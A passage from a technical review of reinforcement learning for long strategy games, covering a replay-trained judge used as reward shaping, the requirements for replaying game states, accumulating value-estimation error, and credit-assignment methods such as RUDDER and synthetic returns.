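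On pairs from games it had not trained on, CivTelescope correctly judged 77.5% of traps and 87.8% of other pairs. Six language models without this training, including GPT-6 Astra, correctly judged 77–82% of the other pairs but only 26–34% of the traps. Warning the frontier models that the visible score can mislead raised their accuracy on traps to only 32–38%. If 26% of all pairs are traps, as in the table, CivTelescope would be right about 85% of the time, compared with 74% for the visible score and 69% for the best of the six other models.

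A judge that saw only the score numbers assessed 11% of the traps correctly, while one that saw everything except those numbers assessed 69% correctly. Most of the information needed to recognise a trap is therefore in the rest of the position.

The source of the labels also mattered. Liu and colleagues trained two judges on the same 3,592 pairs, one with labels from replay results and the other with labels from the preferences of GPT-5.6-sol, a frontier language model. The judge trained on replay results judged 61% of the traps correctly. The other managed 39%, close to GPT-5.6-sol's own 33%. A judge trained on a language model's preferences instead of replays will probably copy that model's mistakes.

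CivTelescope's accuracy on traps fell to 59% under a set of Freeciv rules it had not trained on, which was not clearly better than the best untrained model. A version that predicted a position's final score directly, as a critic does, was right on about 52% of traps, compared with 69% for CivTelescope on the same pairs. This version fitted its training positions well (a correlation of 0.77) but predicted new ones badly (0.16). It was trained on only 2,583 positions, so the result is weak evidence about a critic trained on millions.

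### Turning comparisons into a reward

The judge compares positions, but training needs a number for each one. Liu and colleagues obtain it by comparing the position with *M* reference positions $r_j$ from nearby turns, whose final scores they already know. If $p(s \succ r_j)$ is the judge's probability that *s* will end better than $r_j$, the potential is

$$\Phi(s) = Q\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} p(s \succ r_j)\right)$$

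where *Q* converts a proportion into a score by interpolating between the references' final scores. Suppose that four references ended with 10, 18, 26 and 34 points, and that the judge gives the new position probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 of beating them. The average is 0.6, and the point 60% of the way along the list lies between 18 and 26, at 24.4 points.

The potential can't exceed the best reference score, so it stops distinguishing good positions once the agent scores higher than the references. So every four updates, the program assembles a new set, mostly from the agent's recent games, and adopts it only if the resulting potential still ranks other recent games roughly correctly. The choice of references can determine whether the agent learns. In one run, replacing four references that ranged from 7 to 33 points with four that ranged from 2 to 36 turned a slow decline in training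 scores into a slow rise.

The potential then enters the advantage of each decision. With γ = 1 and *R* for the final score,

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T-1}\lambda^{k-t}\big(\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\big) + \lambda^{T-t}\big(R-\Phi(s_T)\big)$$

This is generalized advantage estimation with the judge's potential in place of a critic and the final score as the only reward. If the judge values a new city correctly, founding it gets credit at once, as it would with an accurate critic. Training used λ = 0.9, so the final score had less than 1% of the weight for any decision more than 44 steps before the end.

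The guarantee that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged offers little protection here, because no separate critic learns to correct the judge's errors.

### Results by training phase

The full training recipe, CivMarshmallow, starts near the end of the game and works backwards (a reverse curriculum). The agent is Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, which controls one of four players. It first plays from positions with 20 turns left, then 40, then 80, and finally plays the whole 120-turn game. Each of the four phases consists of 12 rounds of 64 games, so a complete run takes 3,072 games.

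Liu and colleagues compared the judge with two other rewards. One was the visible score, and the other was the final score alone, measured against other games from the same start. They trained three seeds with each reward. The table shows how much the agent's average final score rose during each phase, on 45 held-out positions played eight times each.

| Turns left at the start | Final score only | Visible score | Judge |
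|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.53 | 2.72 | 0.62 |
| 40 | 7.11 | 3.68 | 3.61 |
| 80 | 5.04 | 0.83 | 8.94 |
| 120 | 2.87 | 4.87 | 2.77 |

The judge gave the largest gain with 80 turns left in all three seeds. Those games start on turn 40, when traps are still common and the judge's potential already separates good positions from bad ones. The potential doesn't separate them in the opening. On turns 10–29, its rank correlation with the final score was about 0.1, compared with 0.35 for the visible score.

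For full games, Liu and colleagues therefore used one of the other rewards in the opening and then shifted to the judge. The judge's weight on turn *u* is

$$w(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u-35)/5}}$$

which gives about 5% on turn 20, half on turn 35 and 95% on turn 50. Starting with the visible score gained 5.21 points in the last phase, and starting with the final score gained 5.15. Both mixtures beat the judge alone in every seed, from the same starting agents. Using the judge first and the final score later gained only 1.76.

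### How much the judge added

The gains look less impressive beside the scores that the agents finally reached in full games:

| Reward | Final score | Games in which the player was eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| Final score, then judge | 23.35 | 4.0% |
| Visible score | 23.29 | 3.5% |
| Final score only | 23.21 | 4.2% |
| Visible score, then judge | 22.37 | 6.0% |
| Judge only | 21.30 | 9.7% |

The best mixture beat the visible score by 0.06 points, but its gains in the last phase ranged from 3.1 to 7.2 across three seeds, too few to establish so small a difference. The mixture with the largest gain, 5.21, finished behind both simple rewards. Training made far more difference than the choice of reward, since the untrained model scored 7.38 and the best prompting-based agent scored 13.23.

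Gains and final scores conflict because agents started each phase at different levels, depending on their earlier training. Before the 80-turn phase, the judge-trained agents had gained only about half as much as those trained on the final score, so they had more left to learn. In one seed, the judge-trained agent gained 11.6 points in the 80-turn phase but still finished at 52.4, the lowest of the nine agents trained with a single reward. It must have started the phase at about 40.8, nearly the same as the untrained model's 40.7. A fair test would train the same starting agent with each reward.

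Elimination explains much of the poor result when the judge was used alone, because an eliminated player scores zero. In the games it survived, the agent averaged about 23.6 points, compared with 24.2 for the agent trained on the final score. Counting only those games removes about two thirds of the gap between the two agents. One possible reason for the eliminations is that many of the judge's labels came from games finished by the built-in players, which may defend an exposed empire better than the agent does.

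The visible score also ranked the agent's full games more accurately than the judge did on every range of turns, for example 0.78 against 0.54–0.60 on turns 50–69. Those rankings mix games with different starts, which again favours the score. The judge still explained 24–26% of the variation in results beyond what the score explained in the 80-turn phase, and 2–11% in the other phases.

The weak opening is the most serious limitation for an agent that neglects cities, because the mixed rewards use the judge only from about turn 35, when a player should already have founded several cities. The comparison also covers scores, eliminations and illegal moves but not the number of cities founded, so it does not show whether any reward made the agent invest more. It is also unclear whether the results apply to tensor-based agents, which usually train on far more than 3,072 games, but these agents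 could learn from the same replay labels because each label is just a number.

The trap test is useful even without a judge. Replaying 96 positions eight times each takes 768 games, the same number as one training phase here. If few pairs from the agent's own games are traps, the designer can keep the visible score as the reward and look elsewhere for the cause of short-sighted play.

### What replay requires of the game

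Measuring average outcomes requires restoring the whole position, including the opponents' settings and everything hidden from the player. Each branch then needs a new random seed. If loading a save also restores the random-number generator and nothing changes the seed, deterministic computer players will play the same game in all eight branches.

To check a result, the same save, seed and actions must lead to exactly the same state. Freeciv developer cazfi (2022) wrote in *Completely restoring the game state from the savegame* that the game had lost this ability by 2001. In the same discussion, cazfi added in 2023 that a game between the standard AI players does repeat exactly if the seed and server code are the same. AI players that run in parallel threads can break this, because the order of events then depends on timing. alain_bkr (2023) reported in *load/save is not idempotent* that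 loading a game and saving it again did not produce the same file. The developers marked that problem as fixed in May 2024. CivHarness tests for exact repetition and discards any branch whose opponents' settings did not load correctly.

The save must also include the agent's memory. *SPROUT* (2026), a system for software-engineering agents, resumes only between the agent's turns, because a mid-turn state has no matching record of the agent's memory. For a tensor-based agent with a recurrent network, the designer has to save the network's memory along with the game.

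OpenSpiel, the library behind four of the eight games in the trap table, can copy a game state with a single command. If an engine can't save snapshots, a program can restart the game and repeat the recorded actions. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system that does this. Replaying works only if the game is deterministic, and it takes longer for later positions. *Planarian* (2026) warns that in games that run in real time, even taking a snapshot can shift the timing of frames and change the outcome.

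Replaying positions is harder in Civilization V, where Chen and colleagues call exact reproduction of their games infeasible and leave replay from saved games to future work. They budgeted 24 hours on four processor cores for each game, so eight continuations of one opening position would take 768 core-hours at that rate. Their predictor needs no replays because it learns from games as played, but those records don't show what would have happened after a different decision in the same position.

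When replays are expensive, it makes sense to concentrate them where they teach the most. Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, do this for language-model agents that search documents and code. After each continuation, their program picks the next position to continue from by estimating where another result would reduce the critic's error most. It then combines the critic's estimate *V* with the average result $\bar G$ of *n* continuations:

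$$\tilde V = \frac{V + n\,\bar G}{1+n}$$

After one continuation, the critic's estimate has half the weight, and after eight it has a ninth. With the same text-generation budget, the trained agent correctly answered 55.4% of the questions in a document-search test, against 48.2% for a method that only compares complete attempts and 46.6% for one that branches from intermediate positions. The gains in locating code were small. In Freeciv, the same rule would use few replays on positions clearly won or lost and more on those where results vary or contradict the judge.

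## Estimating distant value without accumulating errors

An agent with a sound reward and a long discount horizon can still build units when it should found cities, because its estimate of future value may be wrong. Bootstrapping trains each estimate on a later one, so an error near the end of the game passes back through all the earlier estimates, with new errors added along the way.

### A small error at every step

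Suppose five turns remain, the agent earns 1 point in each, and γ = 1. The critic learns from one-step targets, and training leaves every estimate 0.1 below its target.

| Turns left | True value | Target | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.8 | 2.7 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.7 | 3.6 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.6 | 4.5 | −0.5 |

The training loss looks equally good in every row, yet the earliest state has five times the error of the last. In *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026), Xu, Srivastava and colleagues show that the errors add up in this way for any critic at any point in training. Let $e_t = V(s_t) - r_t - V(s_{t+1})$ be the gap between an estimate and its one-step target. The true values satisfy $V_\pi(s_t) = r_t + V_\pi(s_{t+1})$ when nothing is left to chance. Subtracting one equation from the other and adding up the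 steps gives

$$V(s_t) - V_\pi(s_t) = \sum_{k=t}^{T-1} e_k$$

In the running example, a new city will bring in 20 points over the next 119 turns, or about 1,200 steps at ten actions per turn. If the critic falls 0.015 points short at each step, the errors add up to about 18 points, and it values the city's future at about 2. Founding the city then looks worth 0 points and the unit 3, provided that the critic doesn't undervalue positions without the city by the same amount.

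Errors that point in random directions do much less harm. Xu and colleagues calculate that their total grows with the square root of the number of steps, so 1,200 independent errors of typical size 0.015 add up to only about 0.5 points. But the same network evaluates neighbouring positions and tends to make similar mistakes on them. Q-learning also adds a systematic error because it takes the highest of several uncertain estimates, which favours those that are too high. Discounting limits the damage. With γ = 0.99, a constant error can grow to at most 100 times its size at one step.

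### What λ and short segments leave to the critic

Actor-critic agents usually learn from rewards more than one step away, but give distant rewards little weight. In generalized advantage estimation, a reward *k* steps away has the weight $(\gamma\lambda)^k$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls λ = 0.95 a common starting point. With that value and γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of about 0.002.

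| λ (with γ = 0.99) | Weight at 20 steps | At 100 steps | At 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.00001 | almost 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.002 | 0.000005 |
| 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.13 |

At ten actions per turn, a city's first income arrives 200 steps after its founding, so with λ = 0.95 practically all the credit for founding it must come from the critic's value estimates.

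The critic often learns from the same weighted sum. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) defines the critic's target as its current estimate plus the λ-weighted advantage. Information about the city's income then moves back towards the founding in stages, over many updates.

A designer can use a higher λ for the critic than for the actor. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) recommends λ = 1 for the critic when a language model reasons at length and gets a single reward at the end. With λ = 0.95, almost none of that reward reaches the early words. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* also trains its critic on complete returns. In such tasks most of the randomness comes from the model's own choice of words, so complete returns are probably less noisy than in a strategy game.

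A low λ can still work if the critic is trained on enough experience, as it did for the superhuman Generals.io agent, which used λ = 0.9.

Many PPO programs also cut play into short segments and use the critic's estimate in place of the rewards after each cut. At ten actions per turn, a 128-step segment never contains both the founding of a city and its first income, so even λ = 1 can't credit the founding with the income actually received.

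Che, Ivanovic and Pavone (2026), in *Short-to-Long*, give a formula for how much of the critic's error enters its next target. If all its estimates in a segment are off by the same amount, the target *n* steps before the cut inherits this fraction of the error:

$$c_n = \gamma(1-\lambda)\,\frac{1-(\gamma\lambda)^n}{1-\gamma\lambda} + (\gamma\lambda)^n$$

With γ = 0.99917 again, the horizon is 120 turns at ten actions per turn. If λ = 0.95 and there are 128 steps to the cut, 98% of the error carries over into the target. Reducing this substantially requires both a higher λ and a longer segment. Raising λ to 1 alone reduces it to 90%, and lengthening the segment to 1,200 steps alone leaves it at 98%, but doing both reduces it to 37%.

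### Tests with up to a billion recorded steps

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested the two obvious remedies, more data and larger networks. The work was mainly on offline learning, where the agent learns from a fixed store of recorded play without acting during training.

Park and colleagues ran a controlled test in a combination lock environment, where the agent moves along a line of states and chooses between two actions in each. The correct action takes it one state forward, the wrong one sends it back to the start, and it loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal. They trained DQN with one-step and with 64-step targets on lines of 256 to 4,096 states, using γ = 1 and data that covered all states evenly.

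Success fell faster for the one-step version as the line grew. Both versions matched their training targets about equally well, but the one-step estimates were much further from the true values, and their error grew with the number of steps left to the goal. A larger network, a lower learning rate and more slowly changing targets helped little or not at all. A larger network can fit its targets more closely, but that helps little when the targets themselves contain the error.

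They then tested four standard methods on four simulated robot tasks (moving eight cubes, steering a humanoid through a giant maze, and solving two button puzzles), using 1 million to 1 billion steps of stored data. Even with the full billion, no method solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely on the eight cubes. The methods generally did well with two cubes or a smaller puzzle, using data from the same recording program, so poor coverage in the data is unlikely to explain the failures.

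Park and colleagues trained their largest networks, with 591 million parameters, using a version of soft actor-critic that stays close to the recorded actions. These networks were up to 35 times the usual size and took eight days to train. They improved some results, worsened others, and did not master the tasks. An even larger network with a lower learning rate might have done better, but the team lacked the resources to try one.

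Two changes to the horizon helped more. The first was using n-step returns, with *n* set to 25 or 50, so that value passes through fewer estimates. The second was a hierarchical policy, in which an upper network chooses a state to reach 25 or 50 steps ahead and a lower network chooses the actions that lead there. Even with a perfect critic, it is difficult for a policy to work out which small movement serves a distant goal, and the hierarchy splits that problem in two. SHARSA, the paper's own method, combines both changes. It samples 32 possible subgoals from a network that imitates the data and takes the one with the highest n-step value.

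The table shows success rates with a billion steps of data, after 1 million of the 5 million training updates.

| Method | What it shortens | Eight cubes | 20-button puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, one-step | nothing | 0% | 19% |
| Soft actor-critic, n-step | value estimation | 0% | 20% |
| Hierarchical imitation | policy | 20% | 4% |
| SHARSA | both | 20% | 93% |

N-step returns alone had also improved performance on many tasks by the end of training. SHARSA and its variant were the only methods to make real progress on all four, though they did not master them either.

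### Bootstrap error, poor past play and noise

Longer returns help, but the longest possible return is not always best with stored data, because it includes whatever the recorded player did next. Suppose the player founded a city in an excellent place and then left it undefended. With a 50-step return, the loss of the city lowers the estimated value of founding it, even though a better player would have kept it.

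Xu and colleagues put the two errors into one approximate formula. *H* is the number of steps to the end, *L* the average squared gap between estimates and targets, and $\bar A$ the average advantage of the recorded actions, which is negative when they are worse than what the learned policy would do:

$$(\text{error at the start})^2 \approx \frac{H}{n}\,L + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^2 H^2 \bar A^2$$

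The first term is accumulated bootstrap error and the second is bias from poor past play. With *H* = 1,000 and *L* = 0.01, the error at the start is:

| *n* | Recorded actions lose 0.001 points each | Recorded actions lose 0.005 points each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

A longer return cuts the error by two thirds when the records are good, but increases it by more than half when they are poor. PPO largely avoids this bias because it learns from recent play by nearly the same policy. Its returns still measure a city's value to the current agent, given the mistakes that agent makes, so an agent that can't defend cities will learn that they have little value.

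The formula assumes that nothing happens by chance, but in a game every extra turn in the return adds noise. The last column gives the number of games needed for the city's lead to reach two standard errors in the running example, with γ = 1, one step per turn and the same random changes in score as before (a standard deviation of 2 points a turn). These figures also assume that the critic knows nothing about cities, so only the observed rewards can distinguish the two choices.

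| *n* in turns | City's lead over the unit | Noise in one return | Games with each choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −5 | 8.9 | none suffice |
| 46 | 0.2 | 13.6 | about 37,000 |
| 80 | 7 | 17.9 | about 52 |
| 120 | 15 | 21.9 | about 17 |

The longest return works best here even though it is the noisiest, because the city's income grows in proportion to time while the noise grows only with the square root of time. A moderate increase in *n*, say from 5 to 20, doesn't help with this decision. For a decision that pays off on the next turn, such as improving a tile, a long return adds noise but no information. No single value of *n* or λ therefore suits every decision in a Civilization-type game.

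### Methods that avoid a fixed return length

*Transitive RL* builds long estimates out of two shorter ones instead of extending them step by step. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, consider an agent that has to reach any given goal in as few steps as possible. The way from *s* to *g* through a halfway point *w* can't be shorter than the shortest way from *s* to *g*. If a goal *d* steps away has the value $\gamma^d$, this becomes

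$$V(s,g) \ge V(s,w)\,V(w,g)$$

and the best halfway point turns the inequality into an equation. Joining pieces of equal length covers 1,000 steps in about ten rounds, where one-step bootstrapping needs 1,000. Taking the maximum over all possible halfway points would pick out overestimates, so the method considers only states on the same recorded path and replaces the strict maximum with a softer one. The table compares average success on three of the long robot tasks, again with a billion steps of data.

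| Task | One-step | Complete returns | Transitive RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant humanoid maze | 3% | 79% | 79% |
| 20-button puzzle | 19% | 47% | 97% |
| 24-button puzzle | 13% | 37% | 51% |

It also performed as well as the best of six values of *n*, chosen separately for each task. But the rule assumes that values are distances and that the environment is deterministic. A Civilization score is not a distance to a goal, and Park and colleagues leave open whether anything similar works for ordinary rewards.

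Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026), in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, keep the one-step target and add a check on estimates that lie far apart. The best play from any position must be at least as good as repeating the recorded actions for a while and playing well afterwards. With $G_{i:j}$ for the discounted rewards recorded between steps *i* and *j*, one form of the rule is

$$Q(s_i,a_i) \ge G_{i:j} + \gamma^{\,j-i}\max_a Q(s_j,a)$$

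When an earlier estimate falls below the minimum that the rule sets from past play, a penalty pushes it up. A second rule pushes a later estimate down if it implies a higher return than the best play from an earlier position could achieve. Poor past play does no harm through the first rule because it sets a low minimum that the estimate already meets.

On the giant humanoid maze, with a reward only at the goal, the method succeeded in 75.7% of attempts using stretches of 64 steps. One-step learning never succeeded. N-step returns peaked at 38.4% with *n* = 4 and dropped to 6.1% with *n* = 64, as expected from bias due to past play. No true value in this task can be above zero, yet the one-step critic's average estimate became positive and grew past 900 in 14 of 15 runs, which is direct evidence of runaway errors. The penalties prevented this and slowed training by only about 5%.

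The method works less well when outcomes depend on chance, because its rule holds on average but the program applies it to single games. Suppose a new city survives half the time and is then worth 10 points, and is otherwise worth nothing. Its true value is 5. The penalty pulls the estimate up toward the result of each lucky game, and with the default weights the estimate would reach about 6.7 without the companion rule. Abraham and colleagues added random noise to the robots' actions and found that their method did at least as well as one-step learning at every noise level, but such noise is much milder than a war that destroys an empire.

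Value stitching lets the agent choose how far ahead each estimate reaches. In *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching*, Zheng, Zhan and Yan (2026) train one network to predict the reward collected between two states a given number of steps apart. A second network proposes a future state and a number of steps, favouring proposals where the reward collected on the way plus the value of the future state is high. This sum becomes the critic's target. In their small grid example, two recorded routes each contain a good part and a bad part. A three-step return gives a good first move a negative value because a penalty follows later on the same route, while stitching joins the good parts of the two routes.

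Across 30 simpler robot tasks, the method averaged 64%, compared with 59% for the best of eight others. On 20 harder tasks it averaged 12% against 7%, and with four cubes it scored only 1%, so long tasks remain mostly unsolved. Valuing a position by its most attractive future is also risky in a game, because that future may depend on moves the agent doesn't control. For example, an agent might value a position by the one recorded game in which the enemy left its capital empty, even though it can't make the enemy do that.

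Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning uses a gate at each recorded action to determine whether the return should continue. The critic scores the recorded action and several actions sampled from a network that imitates the data. If the recorded action scores at least as high as the best sample, the return continues past it. Otherwise, the return stops there and the critic's estimate replaces the rest.

On a combination-lock task with clean data, the one-step version's error grew a thousandfold as the lock lengthened from 512 to 4,096 states. The 64-step version avoided this growth but failed when even 12% of the recorded stretches contained a wrong action. The gated version was more accurate than both at every length. After 1 million updates on stored data and then 1 million steps of practice, it averaged 74% success on six groups of robot tasks, compared with 62% for Long-Horizon Q-Learning and 49%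 for 8-step returns. Removing the gate gave the lowest average of all.

Of the gated targets, 77% looked only one step ahead and none looked more than six, so the benefit came from extending well-chosen returns slightly. The gate relies on the critic's own ranking of actions, which is a weakness when the agent undervalues cities. To found a city, the agent must produce a settler, move it and order it to settle. If the critic ranks the order to settle below building a unit, the gate closes and the city's recorded success does not count towards the value of the earlier orders.

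### Learning features over short horizons

Short-to-Long changes what the critic's network learns from, whereas the other methods change its targets. Che and colleagues train four value networks on the same play, with discount horizons of 4, 12, 35 and 100 steps. Each network passes its internal features to the one with the next longer horizon, but the longer-horizon network can't alter the shorter-horizon one. Only the 100-step network chooses actions. Networks with short horizons have steadier targets because changes in distant estimates barely affect them. A change in an estimate 32 steps away has 21 times less effect at γ = 0.9 than at γ = 0.99.

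In this study, the agent learned by playing actual games. The method beat a comparable single-network agent on 40 of 57 Atari games, with a median gain of 0.049 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. A single network of the same total size did worse, so the extra parameters alone don't explain the gain. In simulated robot control, the method was behind on average in the first half of training and ahead in the second, perhaps because the features take time to become useful. The horizon never exceeded 100 steps, which is ten turns or fewer in many positions of a Civilization-type game. It remains to be shown that the features help over longer horizons.

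### When a distant goal says little about the next move

Hierarchical agents have a further problem that a perfect critic would not remove. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) trained policies that take a goal as input, and varied how far away the training goals were. At test time, a perfect planner gave every policy the same kind of nearby subgoals. Policies trained on distant goals were worse at reaching these subgoals than policies trained on nearby goals. The drop in performance was severe for policies that only imitated the data and milder for those trained by reinforcement learning.

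This happens because many different actions can lead to the same distant state. Three cubes can be moved to their final places in up to six orders, so the final arrangement gives little information about which cube to pick up first. Zhou and colleagues prove that, once the present state is known, a more distant future state never gives more information about the present action than a nearer one. A network trained mostly on distant goals learns to largely ignore the goal, and still does so when the goal is near.

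One remedy trains a second policy on nearby goals and makes the main policy respond to changes in the state much as the second policy does. The success rate rose from 40% to 57% with two cubes and from 4% to 30% with three, but only from 0% to 3% with four.

If a designer splits a Civilization agent into a planner that sets goals and an executor that pursues them, distant goals give the executor little guidance. "Own ten cities on turn 150" barely helps the executor decide what to do with a settler this turn, while "found a city on this river within eight turns" helps much more. An agent whose only objective is to win doesn't have this problem, because it takes no goal as input.

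### Games with opponents and chance

Most of this evidence comes from simulated robots that learn to reach goals from stored data, in environments with little randomness and no opponent. Errors should also accumulate in strategy games, because the critic's total error is still the sum of its one-step errors, averaged over the possible continuations. How large the errors become in these games is an open question.

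Stored data becomes less reliable when opponents change. If rivals in old games never attacked before turn 80 but current rivals do, long returns from those games overvalue undefended cities. The gate can't detect this because it checks only the agent's own actions. PPO in self-play learns from recent games, although a new opponent can still make the critic's estimates wrong.

Shortening the chain of decisions is the most promising idea to transfer, and it doesn't depend on goals or stored data. The robot that chose zones instead of movements, described in the discussion of the time step, benefited from this under PPO. However, the agent must be able to abandon a plan, for example when a settler's planned route would take it into an enemy army. Xu and colleagues tested a method that commits to eight actions at a time, and it failed completely on both humanoid mazes, partly because it could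 not correct its course during those eight actions.

Rewarding only wins and losses also makes the critic's prediction a probability of winning, so it can be trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for probabilities. Park, Frans and colleagues found that cross-entropy gave better results than squared error on their long tasks. They attribute this to its greater sensitivity to small differences between low values, such as those early in a game the agent will probably lose.

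Before adopting any of these methods, a designer can check whether errors are accumulating. On each turn of a few hundred complete games, the program records the critic's one-step error and the difference between the critic's estimate and the return that followed. Each quantity is then averaged across games for each turn, so that luck cancels out. If the average one-step error stays small throughout but the average difference from the return grows steadily towards the opening, errors are accumulating, and the first thing to try is longer segments with a higher λ for the critic.

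## Linking a late reward to the early decision that earned it

Even with a sound reward and a long horizon, an agent has to learn which of its thousands of decisions influenced the outcome. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines this problem as learning an action's influence on an outcome from finite experience. The finite experience is the main difficulty in a long game, because one early decision has little influence compared with everything else that affects the result.

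### How many games an early decision needs

Suppose that founding a city on turn 10 raises the chance of winning from 50% to 52%. With *n* games for each option, the difference between the two observed win rates has a standard error of about $\sqrt{0.5/n}$. The true difference equals two standard errors when

$$0.02 = 2\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = 5{,}000$$

That makes 10,000 games in all, and even then about half of such comparisons would fall short of two standard errors by chance. A tactical gain can be detected from far fewer examples. In the running example, where the score varies randomly by about 2 points a turn, the unit's 3 points reach two standard errors after about four examples of each choice.

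The agent therefore learns tactics first, which makes the early decision harder to evaluate. If it founds the city in a share *p* of its games, it needs 2,500/(*p*(1 − *p*)) games in total to evaluate that decision. Once it prefers units and founds the city in one game out of 100, it needs about 250,000. The value of founding the city also changes during training, because a city is worth more to an agent that has learned to defend it, so old games become less informative.

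The CivRealm agent's training could have covered about 220 long games. If half of them used one opening and half used another, a difference in win rate between the openings would be detectable only if it were at least 13 percentage points.

An agent can learn the value of an early decision from fewer games if its neural network pools similar decisions, so that every city founded in every game counts as an example. Removing variation in the outcome that the decision did not cause can also reduce the number of games needed. An accurate critic does both, but a critic may learn slowly or accumulate errors when it bootstraps.

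Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, derived how much unrelated rewards hurt. Let Δ be the update that a batch of play makes to the policy at the early decision, and $R_{\text{mid}}$ the total reward that the agent collects between that decision and its consequence. With γ = 1,

$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio} \approx \frac{\lVert\mathbb{E}[\Delta]\rVert^2}{C\,\text{Var}[R_{\text{mid}}] + \text{Var}_0}$$

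where *C* does not depend on the rewards and $\text{Var}_0$ is the noise that would remain without the interval. They tested this in Key-to-Door, a task with three phases. The agent can pick up a key, which earns nothing, then collects apples for points, and finally reaches a door that opens only with the key. An ordinary recurrent agent with γ = 1 learned to take the key when the apple rewards varied little. As they varied more, it did worse, though the delay had not changed.

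### Return decomposition

One family of methods replaces the late reward with earlier ones that add up to the same total. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, train a recurrent network to predict the whole game's return at every step from what has happened so far. If $g_t$ is the prediction after step *t*, the agent receives

$$\tilde r_t = g_t - g_{t-1}$$

The agent receives any difference between the last prediction and the true return as a reward at the end of the game. Each game's total reward is therefore unchanged, and with γ = 1 so is the best policy.

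In the running example, an agent that builds the unit nine times in ten can expect 4.5 points before it chooses. A perfect predictor's estimate rises to 18 when the agent founds the city and falls to 3 when it builds the unit, so the redistributed rewards are 13.5 and −1.5. These are the advantages of the two actions, and the agent receives each one immediately after acting. Later redistributed rewards average zero, so the agent doesn't need to learn to predict them.

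A network can predict the final return accurately without linking it to the early decision that earned it. If that decision was to found a city, the network can ignore it and predict the return from the last turn's map, which shows all the cities. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away" and counter it by giving the network mainly the changes between successive states.

One of the tasks used to test RUDDER resembles an investment. On a 31 × 31 grid, the agent loses a few points for each step towards a bomb and gains a few for each step away, but if it visits the bomb, it has a 50% chance of receiving 1,000 points at the end of the episode. At every delay tested, RUDDER learned to visit the bomb in fewer episodes than Q-learning with λ-weighted returns, a method that learns from complete returns, or tree search. Across 52 Atari games, with three seeds per game, adding RUDDER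 to PPO raised the final score in 29 and lowered it in 23. The gains were clearest in four games chosen for their delayed rewards, such as Bowling.

RUDDER is known to struggle with very long sequences and to produce false rewards whenever its prediction changes without good reason. In the Atari tests, the network worked on chunks of 500 frames. In a strategy game with ten actions a turn, 500 steps would cover 50 turns. The predictor also has to learn from the same games that cities help before redistribution can credit the right step.

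Later methods simplified the prediction. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that fits a reward to each step so that their sum matches the return. Another spreads the return evenly over all steps, and a third fits random subsets of steps, as a compromise between the two.

### Value transport and synthetic returns

Other methods connect two distant moments directly and skip what lies between. Hung and colleagues gave their agent a memory that stores every step and that the agent searches when it needs something from the past. If the agent at time *t′* strongly recalls a memory from time *t*, temporal value transport adds the later value estimate to the earlier reward:

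$$r_t \leftarrow r_t + \alpha\,w\,V(s_{t'+1})$$

Here *w* is how strongly the search picked out step *t*, and α is a discount for the jump. The method leaves out memories from within the discount horizon, which ordinary learning can handle.

In Key-to-Door, the agent learned to recall at the door whether it had taken the key, because it needed this to predict its reward. The recall triggered value transport, which sent value back to the moment of the pickup. The agent learned to fetch the key reliably, while comparable agents without value transport did not. But recalling an irrelevant memory also sends value back, and on one of a set of ordinary tasks the agent did slightly worse with the method than without it. Another problem is that in a Civilization-type game the agent can see its cities, so it has no need to recall founding them and nothing triggers the transport.

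Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, dropped the need for recall. Their network explains each reward as a sum of contributions from all earlier states:

$$r_t \approx b(s_t) + g(s_t)\sum_{k<t} c(s_k)$$

The term *b* is the part of the reward predicted from the current state alone, and the gate *g*, between 0 and 1, sets how much past states count toward the prediction. After training, $c(s)$ estimates how much a state will contribute to later reward. The agent receives this estimate, called a "synthetic return", as soon as it enters the state, usually in addition to the normal reward.

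In a grid version of Key-to-Door, an actor-critic agent without synthetic returns collected the apples but neglected the key. With synthetic returns, it collected both, and *c* spiked when it picked up the key. In the Atari game Skiing, where all penalties for missed gates arrive at the end, the agent with synthetic returns reached human performance in under 1.5 billion steps, while the best run of Agent57, the agent with many discount factors, needed 43.5 billion. These figures come from the best seeds, and Raposo and colleagues report large differences between seeds and high sensitivity to settings.

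The formula assumes that an early state matters at only one later moment, as the key matters at the door, but a city contributes on a hundred turns. The fit also doesn't determine which state gets the credit when two earlier states predict the same reward. For example, if an agent always scouts before it settles, scouting could receive all the credit.

### Hindsight and counterfactual credit

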